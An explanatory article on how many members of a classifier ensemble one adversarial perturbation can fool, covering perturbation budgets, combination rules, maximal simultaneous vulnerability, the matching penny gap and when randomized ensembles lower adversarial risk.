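# How many classifiers in an ensemble one adversarial input can fool

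## What does it mean to fool an ensemble of classifiers?

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed list of labels to an input, such as "3" or "8" to a scanned digit. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, trained for the same task, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. Engineers have used ensembles for decades because several imperfect models together tend to make fewer mistakes than one alone. Over the past decade, researchers have also proposed ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. The idea is that an alteration that fools one member may not fool the others. How far this holds depends on how many members a single altered input can fool at once.

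### The attacker's options

Fooling an ensemble with one altered input is an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the trained model as it is and changes its input at prediction time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur, and separates evasion from poisoning, which takes place during training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters.

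If the attacker could change the input without limit the problem would be trivial, since a photograph of a cat could simply become a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the set of altered inputs x′ that the attacker may use in place of the original x. Usually it contains everything within a distance ε of x:

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The two most common are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate.

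Many experiments on images use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. An image file typically stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8 of the original steps. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image, and the picture still looks much the same to a person. The ℓ2 norm of such a change can reach about 1.74, so the same ε allows very different amounts of change under the two norms. Words have no such scale. For language models, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead count the tokens (the word fragments that such models read) that the attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes.

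These budgets are a convention that makes the problem precise, and real attackers need not keep to them. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that is itself an ensemble. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

A threat model covers what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and parameters of every model and any defence around them, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read predictions. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, and justifies it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*,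 also justify it on practical grounds, because many developers deploy pre-trained classifiers that attackers can also obtain.

A randomized ensemble draws one member at random for each prediction. In the threat model of *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), a white-box attacker knows every member and the probability of drawing it, but does not know the outcome of the draw and cannot influence it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) likewise requires the draw to be independent of the input. The attacker therefore has to choose one perturbation before the draw.

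This setup assumes that the long-run error rate is what matters. An attacker who can resubmit the same input and needs only one error has a much better chance of success. If a perturbation fools members that together have half the probability of being selected, ten independent tries produce at least one error 99.9% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this version of the problem but do not analyze it.

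### Four ways to combine the members

Random selection is the rule that takes the least computation, since the system runs only one member per prediction. Its expected performance on a given set of inputs is the average of the members' performance, so *ATHENA* (2020), which describes a defence built from many weak members, uses it as the baseline for other rules.

Under majority vote, the system runs all members and returns the label that most of them output, though papers define "most" slightly differently. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) takes the most common label, whatever its share of the votes. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, require more than half of the members to agree and reject the input if no label gets that many votes.

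Averaging uses more of each member's output than its chosen label. A neural network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every label, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. The system averages either the logits or the softmax outputs across members and returns the label with the highest average. Under unanimity, the strictest rule, the system returns a label only if every member outputs it and otherwise rejects the input.

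The choice of rule can determine whether an attack works. Suppose five equally weighted digit classifiers receive an image of a 3 with one perturbation added. Two of them output 8, each with a softmax score of 0.95 for 8 and 0.05 for 3. The other three still output 3, each with 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 8. A majority vote returns 3, but averaging the scores gives 0.62 for 8 and 0.38 for 3, so the ensemble returns 8. A unanimity rule rejects the image, and selecting one member at random returns 8 with probability 2/5.

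Under averaging, a confident minority can outweigh a less confident majority. When the averaged outputs are logits, one member can outweigh all the others in an ensemble of any size, because logits have no upper limit. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reported experiments in which majority vote was more robust than summed logits, the method used in most earlier work.

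An ensemble that requires unanimity is harder to fool, because the attacker has to make every member output the same wrong label. Jonas and Evans prove that if no perturbation within the budget fools the averaging ensemble, none fools the unanimous one either. If the right label has a higher average score than some wrong label, at least one member must score the right label higher, and that member will not output the wrong one. However, the unanimous ensemble rejects any input on which its members disagree. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, rejection reduced the error rate on unaltered images to nearly zero, at a rejection rate of 9.7%. An attacker who only wants the system to reject an input needs to change just one member's output.

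### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Adversarial risk is the expected error when every input receives its worst perturbation within the budget. For a deterministic classifier h it is

R(h) = E [ max over x′ in B(x) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ]

where y is the true label, the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels. An ensemble that votes or averages fits this formula directly, since it is itself one deterministic classifier. For a randomized ensemble with members h₁, h₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the indicator gives way to the total probability of the members that x′ fools:

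R = E [ max over x′ in B(x) of Σ pᵢ · 1{hᵢ(x′) ≠ y} ]

The maximum is outside the sum, so the same x′ applies to every member of the ensemble. The value of this maximum at a given input is the maximal simultaneous vulnerability, written μmax. It is the largest share of the ensemble, by weight, that one perturbation can fool.

Nobody can search every perturbation within the budget for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack algorithm and report robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under that attack. The algorithm may miss perturbations that succeed, so robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, 1 − R.

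An ensemble's measured robust accuracy can be much higher than its true robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag illustrate this with an ensemble that picks between two linear classifiers with equal probability. The usual attack follows the average of the two classifiers' losses, moves between their decision boundaries and ends at a point that fools neither. Measured robust accuracy at that input is 100%, but other perturbations of the same size would each fool one classifier, and so fool the ensemble half the time.

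The best-established way to lower the adversarial risk of a single network is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs made against it along the way. In symbols, the trainer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(h(x′; θ), y) ]

where the loss is a smooth stand-in for the error. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts θ so that it does less damage. With an ensemble, the trainer can compute the perturbation from the gradient of one member or from that of the whole ensemble, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) sets out both versions. NIST counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but it is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

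### Why more members need not mean more safety

The argument for ensembles depends on their members failing independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) states it formally for a majority vote among models from a Rashomon set, which is a set of different models that are about equally accurate on the same task. The theorem assumes that an attack fools each member independently, with probability at most p, where p is below one half. Under those assumptions, a large ensemble will rarely be wrong. With p = 0.3, the chance that the attack fools a majority is about 16% for five members and under 2% for twenty-five. But if the same perturbed inputs fool every member, the chance stays at 30% no matter how many members there are.

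A second theorem in the same work relaxes independence to weak correlation. But an attacker has good reason to look for inputs on which the classifiers fail together. Jonas and Evans similarly point out that the classical theory of ensembles assumes inputs arrive independently from one distribution, which no longer holds once an adversary chooses them.

Jonas and Evans, like Perdomo and Singer, illustrate the attacker's problem with a picture of the following kind. The input x is a dot, and the attacker's budget in the ℓ2 norm is a disc of radius ε around it. The ensemble has two members, each with a straight decision boundary 0.8ε from the dot. The part of the disc beyond a member's boundary is its vulnerability region, the set of perturbed inputs that it misclassifies.

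If one line runs to the left of the dot and the other to the right, the slivers lie on opposite sides and no perturbation fools both members. A randomized ensemble that picks each member with equal probability then errs at most half the time, whereas an attacker could make either member alone err every time. If the two lines nearly coincide, so do the slivers, and the second member adds almost no protection. If one line is to the right of the dot and the other above it, the nearest point that fools both members is the corner where the lines cross, 1.13ε from the dot. This is just outside the disc, but an attacker with a budget 14% larger could reach it.

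Real models often resemble the overlapping case. Transferability is the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool another, and Szegedy and colleagues first reported it for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered the test images until the first network misclassified all of them. The altered images fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar strength caused errors on 2 to 3% of images.

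Transfer was therefore partial, and rather weak across the two halves at that strength. Enlarging the same perturbations from a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on the 0-to-1 scale, raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the larger size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. The enlarged perturbations still targeted only the first network. An attacker with white-box access to all three networks could search for a perturbation that fools them together.

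The likely reason is that models trained on similar data learn similar things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows that two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of the 3s and 7s in MNIST end up with similar weights, and therefore similar adversarial examples. NIST cites several papers that found intersecting decision boundaries in different models, which would also give the models similar adversarial examples.

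*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) showed that an attack could evade an ensemble of detectors with only slightly more distortion than the strongest single detector required.

The number of classifiers in an ensemble therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to fool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared pools of MNIST classifiers and found that fooling a pool whose members differed only in their random starting weights took fewer distinct perturbations, relative to the pool's size, than fooling one whose members also differed in architecture, data and training method. They then further trained 20 classifiers from the varied pool on labels from one shared teacher model. Attacks on single classifiers succeeded about as often as before, but an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct perturbations to fool 85% of the pool.

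## How is the largest share of members that one input can fool defined?

An attacker may be able to fool each member of an ensemble separately even when no single altered input fools them all. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define four quantities that distinguish these two situations. All four refer to one input x with true label y, a perturbation budget B(x), and members h₁ to h_M with weights p₁ to p_M that sum to 1. In a randomized ensemble, a member's weight is the probability of drawing it. In other ensembles, every member can have weight 1/M, so the weight of a set of members is its share of the ensemble.

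### The four definitions

The vulnerable subset contains every member that at least one perturbation within the budget fools:

{ i : some x′ in B(x) has hᵢ(x′) ≠ y }

The perturbation may differ from member to member. A simultaneously vulnerable set is stricter. It is a set S of members for which one and the same perturbation works:

some x′ in B(x) has hᵢ(x′) ≠ y for every i in S

There are usually many such sets at a given input. The maximal simultaneous vulnerability is the weight of the heaviest one:

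μmax(x, y) = max over simultaneously vulnerable sets S of Σ pᵢ, summed over i in S

The matching penny gap is the weight that the attacker has to give up because a single perturbation must serve for all members:

gap(x, y) = weight of the vulnerable subset − μmax(x, y)

The name comes from a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable loses. The same game arises in an ensemble of two members when the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. The attacker picks a perturbation that fools member 1 or one that fools member 2, the system draws a member, and the attack succeeds only if the two choices match.

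The unaltered input x is in B(x), so a member that gets x wrong without any attack counts as vulnerable, and μmax includes ordinary mistakes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead compared each model's output with its output on the unaltered image in their MNIST experiments, so a model that was already wrong counted as compromised only if its answer changed. Their pools had mean test accuracies between 98.0% and 99.2%, so the two counts can differ only a little there, but the difference could be large on a harder task.

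The adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble contains a maximum over perturbations, whereas the definition above takes a maximum over sets of members. The two maxima are equal because each perturbation fools a set of members that is simultaneously vulnerable by definition, and each simultaneously vulnerable set has a perturbation that fools all of its members and perhaps others. The average of μmax over the data is therefore the adversarial risk.

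Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove this for infinite collections of members. For example, when a system adds random noise to an input before classifying it, each possible noise value acts as a slightly different member. In this case, μmax is the highest probability of error the attacker can cause.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the same quantity using strings of zeros and ones. Each perturbation gets a string u of M digits, with a 1 for every member it fools and a 0 for every other member. A budget usually contains infinitely many perturbations, but they produce at most 2^M different strings, or 32 for five members. μmax is the largest value of u₁p₁ + … + u_M p_M among the strings that occur. Which strings occur depends on the members, the input and the budget, but not on the weights. The formula holds for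 any closed and bounded set of perturbations, so the budget need not be a ball in some norm.

### A five-member example

Suppose an ensemble has five members and no perturbation within the budget fools member 5. One perturbation fools members 1, 2 and 3, another fools members 3 and 4, and every simultaneously vulnerable set lies inside {1, 2, 3} or {3, 4}. The table applies the definitions to this ensemble for two choices of weights.

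| Quantity | Equal weights (0.2 each) | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the vulnerable subset {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weight of {1, 2, 3} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight of {3, 4} | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| μmax | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Matching penny gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the attacker does best by fooling members 1, 2 and 3, and a randomly drawn member then errs with probability 0.6. With the unequal weights, fooling only members 3 and 4 does more damage, because member 4 alone has half the total weight. Since member 3 is in both sets, the attacker does better with {3, 4} whenever member 4 weighs more than members 1 and 2 together.

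The gap is 0.2 in both columns, although the attacker does more damage in the second. The gap is therefore a poor measure of the level of risk. It is zero when every member is robust, and also when one perturbation fools them all.

The defender would do best at this input by always using member 5. But the weights must be the same for all inputs, and member 5 may be vulnerable at others, so a good choice of weights depends on averages over the data.

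Any subset of a simultaneously vulnerable set is also simultaneously vulnerable, because the perturbation that fools the whole set fools every member of the subset. The example can therefore be described by just two sets, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, whose nonempty subsets make up all nine simultaneously vulnerable sets: the four single members, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and the triple {1, 2, 3}.

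The same reasoning puts limits on μmax. A single vulnerable member forms a simultaneously vulnerable set by itself, and no simultaneously vulnerable set can contain a robust member. Hence

weight of the heaviest vulnerable member ≤ μmax ≤ weight of the vulnerable subset

In the example, this gives 0.2 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 0.8 with equal weights and 0.5 ≤ 0.7 ≤ 0.9 with the unequal weights. An evaluator can estimate both ends of the range by attacking the members one at a time. For ten equally weighted members that are all vulnerable, the range is 0.1 to 1, which is hardly informative.

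Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an example for each end. In one, the members are linear classifiers whose boundaries lie at a distance of exactly ε from x, each in a different direction. Each boundary touches the ball of allowed perturbations at one point, so each member has exactly one perturbation that fools it, and no two members share one. With M such members of equal weight, the attacker can fool any one of them, but μmax is 1/M. They analyze the infinite version, in which the directions follow a continuous distribution, so μmax is 0 and the gap is 1, its highest possible value. The randomized ensemble then has an adversarial risk of zero, even though an attacker could make any single member fail with certainty.

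In the other example, the boundaries are parallel. Each member answers "yes" everywhere within some distance r of a fixed region and "no" elsewhere, and the members differ only in r. If the right answer is "no", the perturbation that moves the input closest to the region fools every member that any perturbation can fool. If the right answer is "yes", the perturbation that moves the input farthest from the region does the same, so the gap is zero in both cases. The gap is also zero for members that apply different cut-offs to the same score. Such members can disagree on many unaltered inputs, so disagreement on ordinary data is poor evidence of a positive gap.

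### Regions and their order

A second work from the same group, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, describes these sets geometrically, through the members' vulnerability regions. The region of member i is

V(i) = { x′ in B(x) : hᵢ(x′) ≠ y }

The vulnerability region V(S) of a set S of members is the intersection of the members' vulnerability regions. The set is simultaneously vulnerable exactly when V(S) is not empty.

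An ensemble of two members has four possible cases. If both members are robust, μmax is 0. If only one is vulnerable, μmax is that member's weight. If both are vulnerable and their regions overlap, μmax is 1. If both are vulnerable but their regions do not overlap, μmax is the larger of the two weights, and the gap equals the smaller. The gap is 0 in the other three cases.

Adding members to a set can shrink its region but not enlarge it. If T contains S, then V(T) lies inside V(S), so any point in V(T) fools all of S and possibly more members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore rank T above S if T contains S and V(T) is not empty. This order is partial because many pairs of sets are unranked. In the five-member example, neither {1, 2} nor {3, 4} ranks above the other because neither contains the other.

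The resulting structure is a lower semi-lattice, which means that for any two sets, the structure has a largest set contained in both, made up of the members they share. It may have no set that contains both. For example, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4} share {3}, but a set containing both would have to include members 1 to 4, and no perturbation fools all four.

A simultaneously vulnerable set is maximal if no other member can be added to it, and optimal if no other such set has more weight. If every weight is positive, an optimal set is always maximal, because adding a member would increase its weight. But a maximal set may not be optimal. With equal weights, {3, 4} in the example is maximal but has a weight of only 0.4, while the optimal set has 0.6. An attacker who starts with member 4 and keeps adding members can't go past {3, 4}, and has to drop member 4 to reach the optimal set. The group's lattice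 climber attack also adds one member at a time, and is meant to reach a maximal set, which may not be optimal.

In practice, an evaluator rarely knows the regions and has only the perturbations that an attack finds. Each perturbation proves that μmax is at least the total weight of the classifiers it fools, but a failed attack does not prove that μmax is any smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag show three photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, on which a standard attack with ε = 4/255 fooled neither of two neural networks, while their own attack fooled both within the same budget.

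The gap between the weight of the vulnerable subset and μmax is harder to estimate than μmax itself, because both measured values are lower limits and their difference can be too high or too low. It is probably too high more often, since a perturbation that fools one network is easier to find than one that fools several.

### Why pairwise tests are not enough

Early work on shared weaknesses compared models two at a time. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tabulated how often adversarial examples made for one image classifier also fooled another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that a model's adversarial examples span a connected space of about 25 dimensions, and found that two different models share a significant fraction of their spaces. These results make shared perturbations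 likely, but they do not determine μmax for three or more members.

Take three members of equal weight, with the budget drawn as a disc of radius ε around x. Each member has a straight boundary 0.4ε from x. If all three boundaries lie in nearly the same direction from x, one perturbation fools all three, so μmax is 1.

If the boundaries instead lie in directions 120 degrees apart, any two of them cross at a point 0.8ε from the centre, inside the disc, so for each pair some perturbation fools both members. But no perturbation fools all three, because moving towards one boundary always moves away from at least one of the others. μmax is therefore 2/3. In both arrangements, an evaluator who checks each pair separately will find that some perturbation fools both members.

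A transfer table can also understate how many members one input can fool. In the second arrangement, the most direct attack on a member moves the input straight towards that member's boundary and away from the other two. Every entry for transfer from one member to another would then be zero, even though each pair has a perturbation that fools both members.

The five-member example has the same ambiguity. An evaluator who knew only which pairs of members one input can fool couldn't tell whether a single input can fool all three members of {1, 2, 3}, so with equal weights μmax could be 0.6 or 0.4.

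Testing triples as well as pairs would solve the problem for straight boundaries in a plane, but not in general. For linear members, each vulnerability region is convex, so by Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 regions in d dimensions share a point, all of them do. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so applying the theorem means testing sets of up to 3,073 members. The regions of neural networks need not be convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

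The number of possible patterns also grows very fast with the number of members. Dbouk and Shanbhag count five for two members, one more than the four arrangements above, because they distinguish which member is the vulnerable one. There are 19 patterns for three members, 167 for four and 7,580 for five. Dbouk and Shanbhag list only 12 of the 19 patterns for three members. They omit the cases where two members overlap while the third is robust, and those where two or three of the pairs overlap without a point common to all three members. Their theorem about the best selection probabilities still holds, because the missing patterns do not affect the step of the proof that uses the list.

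Transfer rates over a data set also don't show how often members fail together. Suppose perturbations made for member 1 always fool member 1, and fool members 2 and 3 on half of the images each. With these same transfer rates, the perturbations fool all three members on half of the images if members 2 and 3 are fooled on the same ones, and on none if members 2 and 3 are fooled on no images in common.

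Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues relate the usual measures to two kinds of attacker. Individual attack success rates describe an attacker who makes a separate input for each model, while transfer rates describe one who uses a single input against the whole pool. They write C(x′) for the set of models that x′ compromises. With equal weights and the same definition of failure, μmax is the largest share of the pool that C(x′) can contain for any x′ within the budget. An input made for one model, or for a chosen group of models, therefore compromises a share of at most μmax. Their own measure is the number of inputs an attacker needs to compromise a given share of the pool. In the five-member example with equal weights, the best single input misses member 4, and a second input would cover the rest of the vulnerable subset.

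### What the count means for each combination rule

For a randomized ensemble the weight fooled is the probability of error, and nothing more is needed. Other rules use the same count differently.

If an ensemble with an odd number of members chooses between two labels by equal-weight majority vote, the vote is wrong exactly when the perturbation fools more than half of the members. An attacker can therefore succeed at an input exactly when μmax exceeds 1/2. In the five-member example, the perturbation that fools {1, 2, 3} makes the vote wrong, but the one that fools {3, 4} does not. An evaluator whose attack stopped at the second perturbation would wrongly conclude that the vote was robust at this input.

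With more than two labels, an input must still fool more than half of the members to fool the ensemble, but that may not be enough. If three of five members are fooled and each outputs a different wrong label, the right label is still the most common, with two votes. Under the stricter rule of Jonas and Evans, which requires more than half of the members to agree, the ensemble would reject the input. Such splits are probably less common than the number of labels suggests. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that when one adversarial image fools two models, they tend to give the same wrong label, even with 1,000 possible labels.

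An ensemble that requires unanimity cannot output a wrong label unless μmax is 1, so in the example member 5 alone prevents a wrong answer. The attacker can still cause a rejection by fooling any one of members 1 to 4 while member 5 remains right.

The average of μmax over the inputs does not determine how often a vote fails, because the vote depends on a threshold. The table compares three ensembles, each with five equally weighted members, two labels and an average μmax of 0.4.

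| Most members that one perturbation can fool | Error rate of a random draw | Failure rate of a majority vote | Rate of wrong answers under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, on every input | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| All five on 40% of inputs, none on the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Three on two thirds of inputs, none on the rest | 40% | 67% | 0% |

The third row is the worst case for a majority vote at this mean, because the attacker never fools more members than the vote requires.

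For five members, the mean equals the average of five rates: the share of inputs on which one perturbation can fool at least one member, at least two, and so on up to five. In the first row these rates are 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and in the second they are all 40%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use a two-label version of this identity to compare randomized ensembles with voting rules. Reporting all five rates would show how both a random draw and a majority vote perform, while reporting only the mean would not.

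Spreading the failures evenly across inputs protected the vote in the first row, where the mean share was below one half, but it harms the vote when the mean is above one half. If one perturbation can fool three of the five members on every input, the mean share is 0.6 and the vote always fails. The mean is also 0.6 if one perturbation can fool all five members on 60% of inputs and none on the rest, but then the vote fails only 60% of the time.

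When an ensemble averages scores, even the exact number of members that an input fools may not determine the outcome, because members differ in confidence. In the earlier example, the perturbation fooled only two of the five digit classifiers, but the averaged scores favoured the wrong label by 0.62 to 0.38.

Dbouk and Shanbhag give a case in which this happens on every input. It has two linear classifiers and two inputs, and a positive score means the right label. The scores are +1 and −3 on the first input, and −3 and +1 on the second. Each member is right on one input, and the attacker's budget is too small to change that. A member drawn at random with equal weights is therefore wrong half of the time. But the average score is −1 on both inputs, so the averaging ensemble is always wrong, even without an attack. If the two inputs are equally common, each member has an adversarial risk of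 50% and the averaging ensemble has a risk of 100%, so an averaging ensemble can be less robust than its least robust member.

Averaging the members' scores can also give the right label when the attacker has fooled every member. Suppose an ensemble has two members and three labels, A, B and C, of which A is right, and a perturbation fools both members. The first scores A at 0.4, B at 0.6 and C at 0. The second scores A at 0.4, B at 0 and C at 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C, so the ensemble returns A. On the same input, choosing a member at random always gives a wrong label, a vote ties between B and C, and a rule that requires unanimity rejects the input.

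This kind of cancellation requires at least three labels. With two labels, if every member favours the wrong one, the average does too, so a μmax of 1 means that the attacker can defeat an averaging ensemble. At the other extreme, if no member is vulnerable, every member scores the right label highest for every perturbation within the budget, and so does the average. Between these extremes, the result depends on the members' scores, so an evaluator has to attack the averaged score directly.

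## When does choosing a member at random lower the risk?

The adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble is μmax averaged over the data:

R(p) = E [ μmax(x, y) ]

A developer who has trained several classifiers could use the most robust one for every prediction instead of choosing one at random. The individual members have adversarial risks R₁, …, R_M, and choosing among them with probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_M) has adversarial risk R(p). Random selection lowers the risk only when R(p) is below the smallest of R₁, …, R_M.

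### Comparing the mixture with its members

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues start with an easier comparison, and prove that a mixture is never worse than its members are on average:

R(p) ≤ p₁R₁ + … + p_M R_M

The proof begins at a single input. Let vᵢ be 1 if at least one perturbation within the budget fools member i, and 0 if none does. Then for every perturbation x′ in the budget,

Σ pᵢ · 1{hᵢ(x′) ≠ y} ≤ Σ pᵢvᵢ

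because x′ can only fool members that are vulnerable. The right side does not depend on x′, so the inequality still holds when the attacker picks the most damaging x′, and the left side is then μmax. It remains to average both sides over the data. The left side becomes R(p). On the right, the average of vᵢ is Rᵢ, because an attacker who faces member i alone succeeds exactly where that member is vulnerable.

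Before averaging, the right side is the weight of the vulnerable subset. The two sides therefore differ at each input by the matching penny gap, which turns the inequality into an equation:

R(p) = p₁R₁ + … + p_M R_M − E[gap]

It follows that the mixture beats its best member exactly when

E[gap] > (p₁R₁ + … + p_M R_M) − min Rᵢ

The right side is the risk added by sometimes drawing a member that is less robust than the best one. If all members are equally robust, the added risk is zero, and any positive average gap makes the mixture more robust than its best member. If two members have risks of 0.40 and 0.46 and the system draws each half of the time, the added risk is 0.03, so the average gap has to exceed 0.03. If the gap is zero at every input, the mixture can at best match its best member.

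A mixture can even have a lower risk than every classifier in the infinite family its members come from. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show this with linear classifiers in the plane and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Half of the data lies at one point with label 1, and a sixth lies at each of three points with label 0, to its left, to its right and below it. The lowest risk any linear classifier can achieve is 1/3, and two classifiers achieve it. One is vulnerable at the left and bottom points, the other at the right and bottom points. At the bottom point, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with one perturbation. Choosing between the two with equal probability gives a gap of 1/2 at that point and 0 elsewhere, so the average gap is 1/12 and the risk falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

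### Two members

The gap depends on the selection probabilities, so the condition above doesn't directly reveal which probabilities are best. Dbouk and Shanbhag find them by separating the part of the risk that depends on the probabilities from the part that does not. Each input has its own set of the zero-and-one strings u that record which members a perturbation fools. A finite ensemble allows only finitely many such sets, so the inputs fall into K groups, each with its own set U_k. If group k makes up a share q_k of the data, then

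R(p) = Σ q_k · max over u in U_k of (u₁p₁ + … + u_M p_M)

The defender chooses only p, and each expression in brackets is linear in p. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, so its graph is made of flat pieces and bends only upwards. The risk is a weighted sum of such maxima, so it has the same shape. Every local minimum of the risk is therefore a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse point, and at least one of the lowest points is a corner of a flat piece.

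With two members there are five groups:

| What the attacker can do at the input | Share of the data | Risk at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | q₁ | max(p₁, 1 − p₁) |
| Fool both at once | q₂ | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | q₃ | p₁ |
| Fool only member 2 | q₄ | 1 − p₁ |
| Fool neither | q₅ | 0 |

Adding up the rows gives

R = q₁ · max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + q₂ + q₃p₁ + q₄(1 − p₁)

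The members' own risks are R₁ = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ and R₂ = q₁ + q₂ + q₄, so q₃ − q₄ = R₁ − R₂. As p₁ increases from 0 to 1/2, the risk changes at a constant rate of (R₁ − R₂) − q₁. From 1/2 to 1 the rate is (R₁ − R₂) + q₁. If q₁ is larger than the difference between the two risks, the first rate is negative and the second positive, so the risk is lowest at p₁ = 1/2, where it equals

½ (R₁ + R₂ − q₁)

If q₁ is smaller than the difference, the risk either rises throughout or falls throughout, and the defender does best to use the more robust member alone. If q₁ equals the difference, choosing between the two members with equal probability gives the same risk as using the more robust one alone.

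The best choice is therefore either to draw the two members with equal probability or to always use the same one, however their risks compare. The attacker knows the probabilities and, at the q₁ inputs, always targets the likelier member. Each extra point of probability on that member raises the risk at these inputs by a fixed amount and lowers it elsewhere by another fixed amount. If the reduction is larger than the increase, the defender does best to keep shifting probability until the other member is never used.

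Suppose each of two members has a risk of 0.5, and on 0.2 of the inputs the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of ½(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 the risk is 0.44, with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.48, and with one member alone it is 0.5.

The largest possible q₁ is the smaller of the two risks, since both members must be vulnerable at each of these inputs. In the example, q₁ could be at most 0.5, which would give a risk of 0.25. No pair of classifiers with these individual risks can have a lower risk, whatever the data. Reaching 0.25 would require both members to be vulnerable on the same half of the inputs, but never to the same perturbation.

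Because of the same limit, mixing some pairs can never lower the risk. If the risks are 0.4 and 1, q₁ is at most 0.4, but the difference between the risks is 0.6. Even with q₁ = 0.4, an equal draw has a risk of ½(0.4 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is worse than the first member's 0.4. In general, a two-member mixture cannot improve on its better member if the other member has more than twice the risk.

Dbouk and Shanbhag apply this theorem to BAT, an earlier method for training randomized ensembles, whose second classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. BAT's developers had tried a range of probabilities and reported 0.9 and 0.1 as the unique best choice, which the theorem rules out. The theorem also holds for the risk on a finite test set, so if an evaluator who varies the probabilities finds a single best value for p₁ other than 0, 1/2 or 1, the attack must have missed some perturbations.

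An older result for a different problem has the same form. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who doesn't know the classifier and has to learn it from its past decisions, as a spammer might learn a filter. The defender switches at random between two classifiers with ordinary error rates e₁ and e₂, which disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best imitation copies whichever classifier the defender uses more often, and is wrong with probability Δ · min(p₁, 1 − p₁). The defender wants to make this number large and its own error rate small, with weights β and 1 − β on the two aims. Vorobeychik and Li prove that the defender should draw equally if

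βΔ > (1 − β) · |e₁ − e₂|

and should use only the more accurate classifier if the left side is smaller. When β is 1/2, this is the two-member condition of Dbouk and Shanbhag with disagreement in place of q₁ and ordinary error rates in place of adversarial risks.

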